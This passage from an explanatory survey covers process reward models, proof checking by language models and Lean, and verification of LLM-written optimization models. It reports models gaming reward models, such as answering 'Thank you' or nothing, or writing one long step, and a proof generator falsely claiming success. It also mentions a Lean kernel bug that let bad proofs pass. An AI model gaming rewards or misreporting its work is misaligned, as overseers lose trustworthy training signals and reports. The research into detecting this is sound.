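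The 53.3% is less impressive than it looks because almost all of the five-point gain over answer rewards comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. On the other four sets, the combination averaged 46.0% and answer rewards averaged 45.3%. But the combination also led by 3.8 and 2.7 points on two other base models, so it probably helps somewhat.

PURE delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. With PRM rewards alone, by training step 270 the model had learned to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gives such an opening a high score even though no solution follows. With a different baseline for the rewards, the model learned to put everything into one very long step.

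Training can collapse even when answers are checked. In a run that combined answer rewards with doubled PRM rewards, very repetitive solutions with right answers began to appear at step 361, and training collapsed by step 365. The answer check kept rewarding these solutions, and the PRM had not learned to penalise the repetition.

### Updating the PRM during training

A fixed PRM may also misjudge solutions unlike those it learned from, and the solver's writing changes as it trains. PRIME therefore updates the PRM alongside the solver. It uses an implicit PRM, which takes its score $r_\phi(y)$ for a solution from two models' probabilities. In each round, a program checks the solver's answers, and the results update the PRM through the loss

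$$L=-\big[o\log\sigma(r_\phi(y))+(1-o)\log(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y)))\big] $$

where *o* is 1 if solution *y* has the right answer and 0 otherwise. The score splits into a reward for each token, which PRIME combines with the outcome reward.

This keeps the PRM current without new step labels, but it still learns only from final answers. Ye and colleagues object that such PRMs lack accurate step scores. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9%, against 48.3% for their own answer-only model from the same base. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

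### Letting answers decide when the PRM counts

When GRPO rewards only final answers, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group about 66% of the time. In *VeriGate*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems before training, and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

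VeriGate uses the PRM only for these problems. The advantage for step *j* of attempt *i* is

$$A_{i,j}=\begin{cases}A_i^{\text{GRPO}} & \text{if some attempts are right and some wrong}\\[4pt] \dfrac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)} & \text{if all are wrong}\end{cases}\qquad c_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the PRM's score for step *k*, $S_i$ is the number of steps, and $\bar c$ and σ(*c*) are the mean and standard deviation of *c* over all steps in the group. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six test sets.

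| Training reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers only, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Answers only, Dr. GRPO (a corrected version) | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step advantages on every problem | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Restricting the PRM to failed groups matters much more than how VeriGate combines the scores. VeriGate beats Dr. GRPO, which has no PRM, by only 1.2 points. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate raised average accuracy to 43.6%, from 42.0% with GRPO.

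The reported improvements over GRPO, about 20% and 12%, are averages of relative gains, so one more right answer on the 30-problem AIME test counts as a 50% gain for the larger model.

The model trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 from the PRM used in training but 0.03 from a second PRM, Math-Shepherd, which is evidence that it exploited the first. VeriGate's model scored 0.20 and 0.14, so it seems to have exploited its PRM much less. It may still have some incentive to pad its attempts, because *c* adds up future scores. The researchers prove that raising or rescaling *c* equally across a group has no effect, but the proof doesn't cover a single attempt that grows longer than the others.

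Ye and colleagues went further and never used the PRM's scores as rewards. Their method, PROF, generates more attempts than it needs and uses the scores to decide which to keep. Each attempt gets a measure of how well its steps agree with its outcome:

$$q_i=o_i\left[\frac{1}{H_i}\sum_{h=1}^{H_i}r_i^h-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}(H_i=1\text{ or }H_i\ge H_\lambda)\right]$$

The outcome $o_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, $H_i$ is the number of steps, and λ is a penalty for having only one step or too many. PROF keeps correct and wrong attempts in numbers as equal as possible. For example, if 10 of 16 attempts are correct and it keeps eight, it keeps four of each. It keeps the correct attempts with the highest step scores, and it chooses the wrong ones either at random or by lowest step scores. GRPO then trains the model on these attempts using only answer rewards.

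| Average accuracy (%) | GRPO | Step scores added to the reward | PROF, filtering right attempts | PROF, filtering both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

Filtering the correct attempts helped all three models. Filtering the incorrect ones as well hurt Llama, perhaps because the PRM was trained on Qwen solutions and scored Llama's less reliably. Using a much weaker PRM lowered the best result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B only from 51.7% to 51.0%.

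PROF is meant to discard solutions like the fence one, but does so only roughly. Claude judged that 26.3% of the right answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B had flawed reasoning. Discarding the half with the lowest step scores removed 65.9% of these flawed answers, while discarding half at random would remove 50%. After training, 6% of the PROF model's right answers on the test problems had flaws, compared with 8% of the GRPO model's.

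Adding step scores to the reward doesn't always fail. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, estimate how much each token influenced the PRM's score for its step. They then add a reward to the GRPO advantage:

$$\tilde A_i=\hat A+\alpha R_s(1+\eta w_i)$$

$R_s$ is the PRM's score for the step, and $w_i$ is the token's share of the influence. The constant α sets the weight of the PRM's score, and η sets the weight of the differences between tokens. The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on seven test sets from 48.0% to 53.8% and also helped three smaller models.

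The result conflicts with the losses Ye and colleagues saw. Wu and colleagues used a different PRM, designed for long reasoning. They also gave each token only its own step's reward, so later steps could not make up for a bad one. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered.

### Was DeepSeek right to drop PRMs?

In January 2025, DeepSeek-AI gave three reasons for not using PRMs to train DeepSeek-R1. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. They are also hard to check, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, models exploit a learned PRM, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates training. DeepSeek thought that PRMs could help rank answers or guide a search, but that their benefits in large-scale training didn't justify the extra computation.

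The objection about labels has weakened most, because consensus filtering and verifiers that reason before judging now find errors much better than the PRMs of 2024 did. Defining steps is still a problem, though a smaller one in mathematics, where line breaks usually work. PURE's one-step solutions show that a model can manipulate step boundaries, and PROF needs a penalty to prevent this. PRIME avoids the problem by rewarding tokens instead of steps.

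The experiments support DeepSeek's concern about exploitation. Summing step rewards made training collapse almost immediately, and even PURE's PRM-only training eventually produced empty answers. The more stable methods keep answer checks and limit what the PRM can do. They usually score a few points higher than GRPO, but PROF has to generate extra attempts and every method except PRIME needs a separately trained PRM. The solvers in these experiments had at most 9 billion parameters, so DeepSeek's judgement about large-scale training remains largely untested.

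The leading laboratories publish little about the rewards they use in 2026. In their August 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues describe checkable answers as the most direct source of feedback at scale, and warn that learned scores are only proxies for what developers want. The survey covers published research, so it would not include any undisclosed use of step rewards by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

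## How are proofs checked when there is no final answer to match?

A proof problem states its conclusion in advance, so a checker has to judge the argument instead of comparing the last line with an answer key. Language models can do this, but they often accept flawed proofs. Proof assistants such as Lean check every inference mechanically, but only once someone has translated both the theorem and its proof into code.

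### Why answer-based labels stop working

Suppose the task is to prove that a straight fence with *n* gaps needs *n* + 1 posts. One attempt starts with a single post and shows that each new gap adds exactly one more post. Another checks fences with one, two and three gaps, then claims that the pattern always holds. Both attempts end with "*n* + 1 posts", as will nearly every rollout from any of their steps, so Monte Carlo labels would mark every step correct. GRPO would give every attempt the same reward for its conclusion, so the model would learn nothing.

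The second attempt is a bad proof even though it contains no false statement. A proof checker must check whether each claim has enough support as well as whether it is true. Training on final answers doesn't seem to teach this. Shao, Luo and colleagues reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) that models trained that way often call a proof valid when it has obvious logical flaws.

### Checking proofs by strong models

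*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models check this kind of work. It uses 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. The researchers kept 200 solutions, 78.5% of which answered open-ended questions. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps, and each label went through three rounds of review.

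The labelling rules were strict. A step counted as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or used a result without stating and applying it properly. By this standard, 42% of the steps were wrong, and only 4 of Claude's 72 solutions were entirely correct.

The table compares the first-error F1 scores of some of the 29 verifiers tested with their scores on ProcessBench, the older test of finding the first wrong step.

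| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |

GPT-5 scored highest on Hard2Verify, at 69.7, and the best open model, gpt-oss-120B, scored 60.6. Pandit and colleagues describe a score of 37.3 as worse than random guessing, but their baseline of 50 only makes sense for yes-or-no verdicts. Solutions average about nine steps, so a random guesser would rarely pick the right step.

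The low scores were mainly due to leniency. Weaker verifiers accepted a larger share of the correct steps but caught a smaller share of the wrong ones, and the weakest accepted almost every step, correct or not.

They were especially likely to approve claims that lacked enough support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point, then treated them as equal everywhere. The human labellers caught the error, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open verifier, accepted the step without mentioning it. In another solution, it accepted a proof by cases that left out a case.

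The drop from ProcessBench may come from the harder problems, the stronger models that wrote the solutions or the stricter labelling, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. The solver's strength seems to matter. When the three models that wrote the solutions were used as checkers, all three caught Claude's mistakes more easily than those of the other two, stronger models.

Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its F1 for judging individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. But taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely helped. Pandit and colleagues suggest that one careful check works better than many quick ones because a proof has to be followed in order.

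They also report that checking is easier than solving, because models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they wrote correctly. This result shows only that the models did better than a verifier that approves every step. Such a verifier would be right about exactly the steps that were written correctly, so the two shares would be equal.

### Training a model to admit its mistakes

DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models when it trained DeepSeek-R1 on problems with known answers. It had no such answers for proofs, so Shao and colleagues trained a language model to provide the reward. The method has four parts.

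**A verifier.** The researchers collected 17,503 problems from online olympiad archives and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier reads a proof, lists any problems and predicts the score. If the expert's score is *s* and the prediction is *s′*, its reward is

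$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

provided that the response follows the required format.

The verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the flaw it reports is invented. Experts therefore also scored the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used these scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the proof's score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its proof scores less accurate. The meta-verifier also produced these quality figures, so they may overstate the improvement.

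**A generator that judges itself.** A third model, the generator, writes proofs and gets its reward from the verifier. At first, when it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore made honest assessment part of the reward:

$$R=0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_{\text{score}}(s',s)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

$R_Y$ is the verifier's score *s* for the proof, *s′* is now the score that the generator gives itself, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ rates the written self-assessment. If that assessment gets full marks, the rewards are:

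| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Admitting a flaw always earns more than hiding it, and fixing it earns the most. In practice, a false claim of success would earn even less than the table shows, because its written assessment would seldom get full marks.

**Automatic labelling.** As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers ran the verifier many times on each new proof. Whenever it reported a problem, they ran several meta-checks on the report and accepted it if most of them confirmed it. If they accepted enough reports with the lowest score given to a proof, the proof got that score. If they accepted no report of a problem, it got a score of 1. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent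 them to experts. The method works because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced all human ones.

For the hardest problems, the finished model started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs in response to the criticisms, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs, so the contest results are much better evidence than the paper's results on DeepSeek's in-house problems and the 2024 IMO shortlist, which DeepSeek's own verifier marked. The model's proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems it usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs.

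### Checking a shorter version

Reasoning models often write long working, full of abandoned attempts and repeated calculations. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) have a language model condense this working before their verifier reads it. The summary keeps only the steps that lead to the result, and the verifier looks for the first wrong step. The summaries also make human labelling quicker, and the researchers collected over 40,000 expert annotations.

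They ran the verifier several times on each solution and chose to label the solutions where its answers disagreed most. In training, the verifier gets a reward of −1 if it is wrong about whether a solution contains an error. Otherwise the reward is $\lambda^{d}$, where λ is between 0 and 1 and *d* is the distance between the reported step and the true one. With a λ of 0.5, the verifier gets a reward of 0.5 if it misses by one step and 0.25 if it misses by two. ProcessBench gives no credit for a near miss.

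On the researchers' own test set of 2,200 solutions, OPV, the 32-billion-parameter verifier, had an F1 of 83.1 for judging whether a solution was sound, compared with 76.3 for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. When the models also had to identify the exact step, the scores were 74.7 and 67.3. The test set came from the same labelling project as the training data, which probably favoured OPV. On ProcessBench, OPV scored about three points lower than Qwen3-Max-Preview.

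The researchers also ran OPV on 674,000 solutions from a public training set that had been filtered by final answer. OPV flagged about 8% of them, and experts agreed with 44 of 50 sampled flags, so about 7% of the solutions probably had flawed reasoning. In two of the six false alarms, the solution was sound but its summary had left a logical gap. Summaries could also make OPV miss an error by leaving out or silently repairing a faulty step.

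### Splitting a proof into modules

Another way to give the verifier less to read is to split the proof into parts. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, borrow the structure of formal proofs but keep ordinary language. Their method has four stages:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument from one to the other.
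2. The model checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct.
3. Another call to the model reads all the objections and decides which ones matter, according to how strict the user wants to be.
4. The whole process runs several times, and the proof fails if any run rejects it.

For example, in a proof for a 2024 IMO problem, an early module shows that a set can't contain both a number *d* and its negative −*d*. A later module treats this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2. The change is easy to miss in a long proof, but here the verifier's input places the earlier conclusion right next to the argument that misuses it.

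Barkallah and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify with this modular method and by showing it the whole solution. After eight runs, both approaches had found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof.

They also tried it on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. The modular method found more of these mistakes, but it still missed about 40% of them after eight runs. A third test used AI-written proofs of research problems, for which expert referees had recorded where each error was and what was wrong. With GPT-5.5, a single modular check found 66% of the errors and an ordinary check found 54%, with about equal precision. The test included only 24 errors, so the difference is about three errors.

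The rewriting is a weak point because the modules may not quite preserve the original proof's meaning. The researchers add a step comparing the two versions to reduce this risk. They suggest training models to write their proofs as modules from the start.

### Accepting a proof only if every pass accepts it

Repeated checks of the same proof can disagree, so developers need a rule for combining the results. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, run their verifier on each proof eight times and accept the proof only if it passes every time.

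Suppose each pass has a 0.4 probability of catching a particular flaw. If the passes are independent, the probability that all eight miss it is

$$(1-0.4)^8\approx 0.017$$

or 1.7%. A majority vote would be a poor choice here, since at least five of the eight passes would catch the flaw only 17% of the time. But requiring all eight to accept also makes it harder for a sound proof to pass. If each pass wrongly rejects it with probability 0.05, the proof survives with probability

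$$(1-0.05)^8\approx 0.66$$

so the rule would throw out a third of such proofs.

Real passes behave very differently. Kong and colleagues tested the rule on 94 proofs held out of training. The last row of the table gives the results expected if the passes were independent and every proof had the average chance of acceptance for its kind.

| Rule | Sound proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) |
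|---|---|---|
| One pass | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| All eight must accept | 79.4 | 85.0 |
| All eight must accept, if independent | 19 | over 99.9 |

The rule's harm and benefit were both far smaller than they would have been if the eight passes were independent, because all eight come from the same model, which tends to miss the same flaws each time. An average catch rate of 0.4 could mean that every flaw has a 40% chance of being caught on each pass, or that the model always catches 40% of flaws and never catches the other 60%, in which case eight passes would still miss 60%. DeepSeek's 64 checks have the same limitation, so passing all of them is good evidence that a proof is correct, but not 64 independent pieces of evidence.

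The benchmark contains 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Experts read each proof to the end, because the first error is sometimes only a slip in notation and a later one invalidates the argument. The scores below are for single passes by general models.

| Model | Sound proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Rejected for the right reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
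| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 30.7 |

Even GPT-5.5 rejected only a little over half of the flawed proofs for an adequate reason. Most of the flaws it missed were reasoning errors, and 22% were structural, such as an incomplete argument. It also rejected 95 sound proofs, nearly always because it mistook a normal omission or a harmless choice of notation for a serious error.

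On the 31 problems used to test both proof writing and proof checking, models that wrote better proofs also rejected more flawed proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But they also tended to reject more sound proofs, so writing ability was only weakly related to the overall checking score.

### Can smaller models do the checking?

Running a verifier eight or 64 times takes a lot of compute, so it matters whether a smaller model works well enough. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compares four open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on human-graded olympiad proofs. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on sound proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini. The smaller models were also up to 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof three times.

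Most of their extra mistakes came from accepting flawed proofs. Sometimes a model repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. Other times it noticed a gap, filled it with its own argument, and credited the proof with that argument.

Naik and colleagues used another AI system, Claude Code, to search for instructions that would prevent these mistakes. One of the best was to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial, so the verifier's habit of filling gaps helps it find them. The final method calls the verifier 12 times, using eight different sets of instructions, and accepts a proof if at least eight of the calls accept it. On one of the three datasets, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the same as the large models.

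Smaller models can check olympiad proofs about as well as much larger ones, but this result compares 12 specialised calls to a small model with a single call to a large one. Stricter instructions do not always help. One prompt that demanded a rigorous check of every step lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3% because the model rejected so many sound proofs.

Balanced accuracy can also hide what kind of mistakes a small model makes. On the harder AdvancedMathBench proofs, Intern-S2-Preview-35B scores only about nine points below GPT-5.5 in balanced accuracy, but it rejects barely half as many flawed proofs, which makes it much less useful as a safeguard.

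Special training can close this gap too. Kong and colleagues trained the same 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations and additional repaired proofs. With the eight-pass rule, it scored 82.1 on the 94 held-out proofs, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. Not all the training data has to come from experts. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept only proofs on which five judgements from three language models agreed, and had people check samples of each kind of proof. This took under 100 hours of human work instead of an estimated 1,200. Training on about 20,000 of these examples raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4% on the paper's own test set.

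### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof spells out every inference in code, so software can check it against the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular system for this among mathematicians. Its central program, the kernel, checks each proof, and its library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can use.

Writing formal proofs used to take a great deal of work. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean.

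AI developers also use Lean to check new results. *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* (The Next Web) reports that OpenAI's agents proved in September that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", and that its GPT-6 Astra model needed a further 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with no human-readable paper, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The next day, the Lean community certified that the code proves Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can therefore be confident that the result is true before anyone understands why.

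This confidence depends on the kernel being sound. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a bug that could let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of anything. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have the same bug, so running a second checker gives some protection, though a proof could exploit separate bugs in both.

A more ordinary risk is that the code proves the wrong statement. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that, if *n* is at least 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy

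$$a^n+b^n=c^n$$

A natural way to write this in Lean is to say that the two sides differ for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous because Lean will accept the proof. Suppose someone added the condition that *a*, *b* and *c* are all odd. The left side would then be even and the right side odd, so a proof would take one line. Every step would be correct, but the proof would cover only a trivial case of Fermat's theorem.

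A formal proof sometimes covers less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of the results it published in October. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper.

Checking a statement can take a lot of work. Another company, Axiom, has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right, since a badly wrong one would probably have made the theorem false and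 impossible to prove.

Comparator, a tool on Lean's package site Reservoir, takes the theorem in one file and the submitted proof in another. It checks that the two match and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. An AI system therefore can't replace the theorem with an easier one without being detected, but a person still has to read the first file and decide whether the theorem is the one the mathematicians meant.

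## What changes when the thing to check is an optimization model?

An optimization model is a list of requirements rather than a chain of deductions, so it is harder to say which step is wrong. An error can also easily leave the final number unchanged. But a computer can rerun an optimization model with different data, which it can't do with a written solution.

### Planning a bakery's day

A bakery earns 5 dollars per cake and 4 per pie. It has oven room for 10 items, moulds for 6 cakes and tins for 8 pies, and it must bake at least 2 pies. With *c* cakes and *p* pies, the problem becomes

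$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & 5c+4p\\ \text{subject to}\quad & c+p\le 10,\quad c\le 6,\quad p\le 8,\quad p\ge 2,\quad c\ge 0\\ & c \text{ and } p \text{ whole numbers}\end{aligned}$$

The decision variables are *c* and *p*, the objective is 5*c* + 4*p*, and the remaining lines are constraints. A plan is feasible if it satisfies every constraint, and all such plans form the feasible set. The best plan is 6 cakes and 4 pies, worth 46 dollars. Cakes earn more, so the bakery fills its moulds and uses the rest of the oven for pies.

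In *Large Language Models for Operations Research*, Xiu, Li and colleagues (2026) write the general problem as choosing **x** to minimise *f*(**x**), subject to inequalities *g*(**x**) ≤ 0 and equations *h*(**x**) = 0. Maximising profit fits this form because it is the same as minimising negative profit.

To build an optimization model, a language model writes a formulation from the problem text, then writes solver code. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines correctness by how these three match. The formulation must express what the text asks for, and the code must implement the formulation. Either requirement can fail while the other is met. For example, the code may leave out the constraint *p* ≤ 8 even though the formulation includes it.

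### Why the right value is not enough

Researchers usually score generated optimization models by value match, which means they run the code and compare the optimal value with a reference. Suppose a language model omits the tin limit from the bakery's optimization model. The best plan is still 6 cakes and 4 pies, worth 46, so the faulty optimization model passes. If the bakery later has only 1 mould, the correct model gives 1 cake and 8 pies, worth 37, but the faulty one gives 1 cake and 9 pies, worth 41, although the bakery has only 8 tins.

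The table shows what happens with the original data when each constraint is missing.

| Missing constraint | Best plan | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 cakes, 4 pies | 46 |
| Oven room | 6 cakes, 8 pies | 62 |
| Cake moulds | 8 cakes, 2 pies | 48 |
| Pie tins | 6 cakes, 4 pies | 46 |
| At least 2 pies | 6 cakes, 4 pies | 46 |

Value match misses half of these errors because the oven and the moulds alone determine the best plan. Often only some of a problem's constraints determine the best plan. In a linear problem that allows fractions, the best plan usually lies at a corner of the feasible set, where as many constraints meet as there are variables. A problem with 10 variables and 50 constraints could then lose 40 constraints and keep its optimal value.

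Some researchers also allow a margin of error. *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs* (2024) accepted values within 5% of the reference. Under that rule, the bakery's model would also pass without its mould limit, since 48 is about 4% above 46.

Value match can also reject a correct model. If the code measures profit in cents, it returns 4,600 instead of 46, though the plan is the same. The reference answer may also be wrong. Li and Hai (2026) note in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* that other researchers had to correct the answers in two well-known benchmarks, NL4OPT and IndustryOR, before using them.

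Li, Guo and colleagues gave 484 problems to 13 language models to measure how often value match hides errors. Experts in operations research, the field that studies such decision problems, then examined all 6,292 outputs. The table shows six of the language models.

| Language model | Value match (%) | Fully correct (%) | Structural errors among value matches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3 | 71.9 | 20.4 |
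| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6 | 85.1 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.5 | 81.2 | 5.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.2 | 79.3 | 1.0 |
| ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B | 73.1 | 50.4 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.9 | 53.5 | 24.5 |

Across all 13 models, 580 of the 4,788 outputs that matched on value (12%) contained a structural error. The highest rate was 31.1% (110 of 354), from an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for optimization. Counting these errors also changes the ranking. SIRL, a model trained with rewards from running the solver, ranks first by value match but seventh by fully correct outputs.

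These rates are probably too high for the strongest current models on similar problems. Li and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because the two models made too few mistakes on these fairly easy problems. They still expect such models to make structural errors on harder ones.

In *ModelEquivBench*, Zhu and Xu (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 on 173 problems, each worded in two ways, and found no false acceptances by strict value match. But their system proved a difference between the feasible sets in only 13 cases, so the test offered few chances to catch an error like the missing tin limit.

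### Eighty-three types of error

Li and colleagues sort structural errors into four families. The table gives one type from each, applied to the bakery.

| Family | Types | Example | In the bakery | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 18 | A coefficient on the wrong variable | Cakes earn 4 and pies earn 5 | 48 |
| Variable | 18 | A whole-number variable made continuous | The plan may include half a cake | 46 |
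| Constraint | 31 | An inequality in the wrong direction | At most 2 pies, not at least 2 | 38 |
| Implementation | 16 | A constraint missing from the code | The formulation has the 2-pie minimum, but the code doesn't | 46 |

An implementation error is a difference between the formulation and the code. If the formulation is wrong and the code matches it, only the formulation has an error, so the same mistake isn't counted twice.

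Variable errors were the most common, appearing in 1,126 of the language models' 6,292 outputs. Implementation errors appeared in 675, constraint errors in 571 and objective errors in only 92. More than half of the implementation errors came from one small model, Qwen3-4B.

Some of the numbered types overlap. If a rule requires exactly one service centre per customer but the formulation allows at most one, the error could count as a misread quantifier, an equality replaced by an inequality or a constraint that is too weak. The classification also includes faults that may only slow the solver, such as redundant variables. In one of its examples of a unit error, the length of each time slot is left out of the electricity bill. If all slots have the same length and the objective contains nothing else, this makes the reported cost wrong but doesn't change the best plan.

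The researchers could build clean examples of only 58 of the 83 types from their 484 problems. The other 25 mostly need more complicated problems, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often those types occur.

### Four conditions that help in mathematics

Four conditions make step checking easier in mathematics:

1. A checker can judge a step from what comes before it.
2. The first error settles the matter.
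3. The answer and the steps usually stand or fall together.
4. A final check is cheap and reliable.

None of them holds perfectly even in mathematics, as trace errors and self-correcting solutions show. All four are weaker for optimization models.

#### Judging a step from what comes before it

Many PRMs, such as the one Luo and colleagues trained, judge a step from the question and the earlier steps. To do the same for optimization, researchers first have to decide what counts as a step. *Beyond Verified Answers* (2026) divides an output into the interpretation of the problem, the variables, the objective, the constraints, the complete formulation and the code. *Large Language Models in Operations Research* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a similar sequence that ends with running and correcting the code.

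Some of these steps are easy to judge in order. Anyone who has read the bakery's problem and knows that *p* means pies can see that *p* ≤ 8 is right. But a missing constraint has no line to check, and a checker can't tell that it's missing until the formulation is finished.

Other lines are right only if a later line completes them. Suppose a company chooses which warehouses to open, with $y_i$ equal to 1 if warehouse *i* is open and 0 if not, and $x_{ij}$ the amount it ships to customer *j*. These definitions are sensible, but they work only if the formulation later connects them:

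$$\sum_j x_{ij}\le M_i\,y_i$$

Here $M_i$ is the most that warehouse *i* can ship. Without this constraint, a closed warehouse can still supply customers. StepORLM, a method for training language models on modeling steps, is also based partly on the argument that early steps depend on later ones. A checker that reads the whole formulation avoids this difficulty, but it can't guide a language model that is still writing.

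#### Stopping at the first error

Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first error in each solution. This loses little in a calculation, because later lines usually depend on the mistake. The bakery's constraints, however, don't depend on one another. If a language model swaps the two profits and also leaves out the tin constraint, correcting the profits doesn't restore the missing constraint. Which error comes first depends only on whether the objective is written above the constraints, and either order is valid.

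Someone who wants to repair an optimization model therefore needs a list of all its errors. Some errors can still follow from earlier ones, since a wrong variable can spoil every constraint that uses it, and the code can inherit mistakes from the formulation. In the expert labels from Li and colleagues, the 2,084 faulty outputs had errors in an average of about 1.2 families, so most of them probably had errors in only one. That average doesn't separately count multiple errors within the same family.

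#### Answers and steps that stand or fall together

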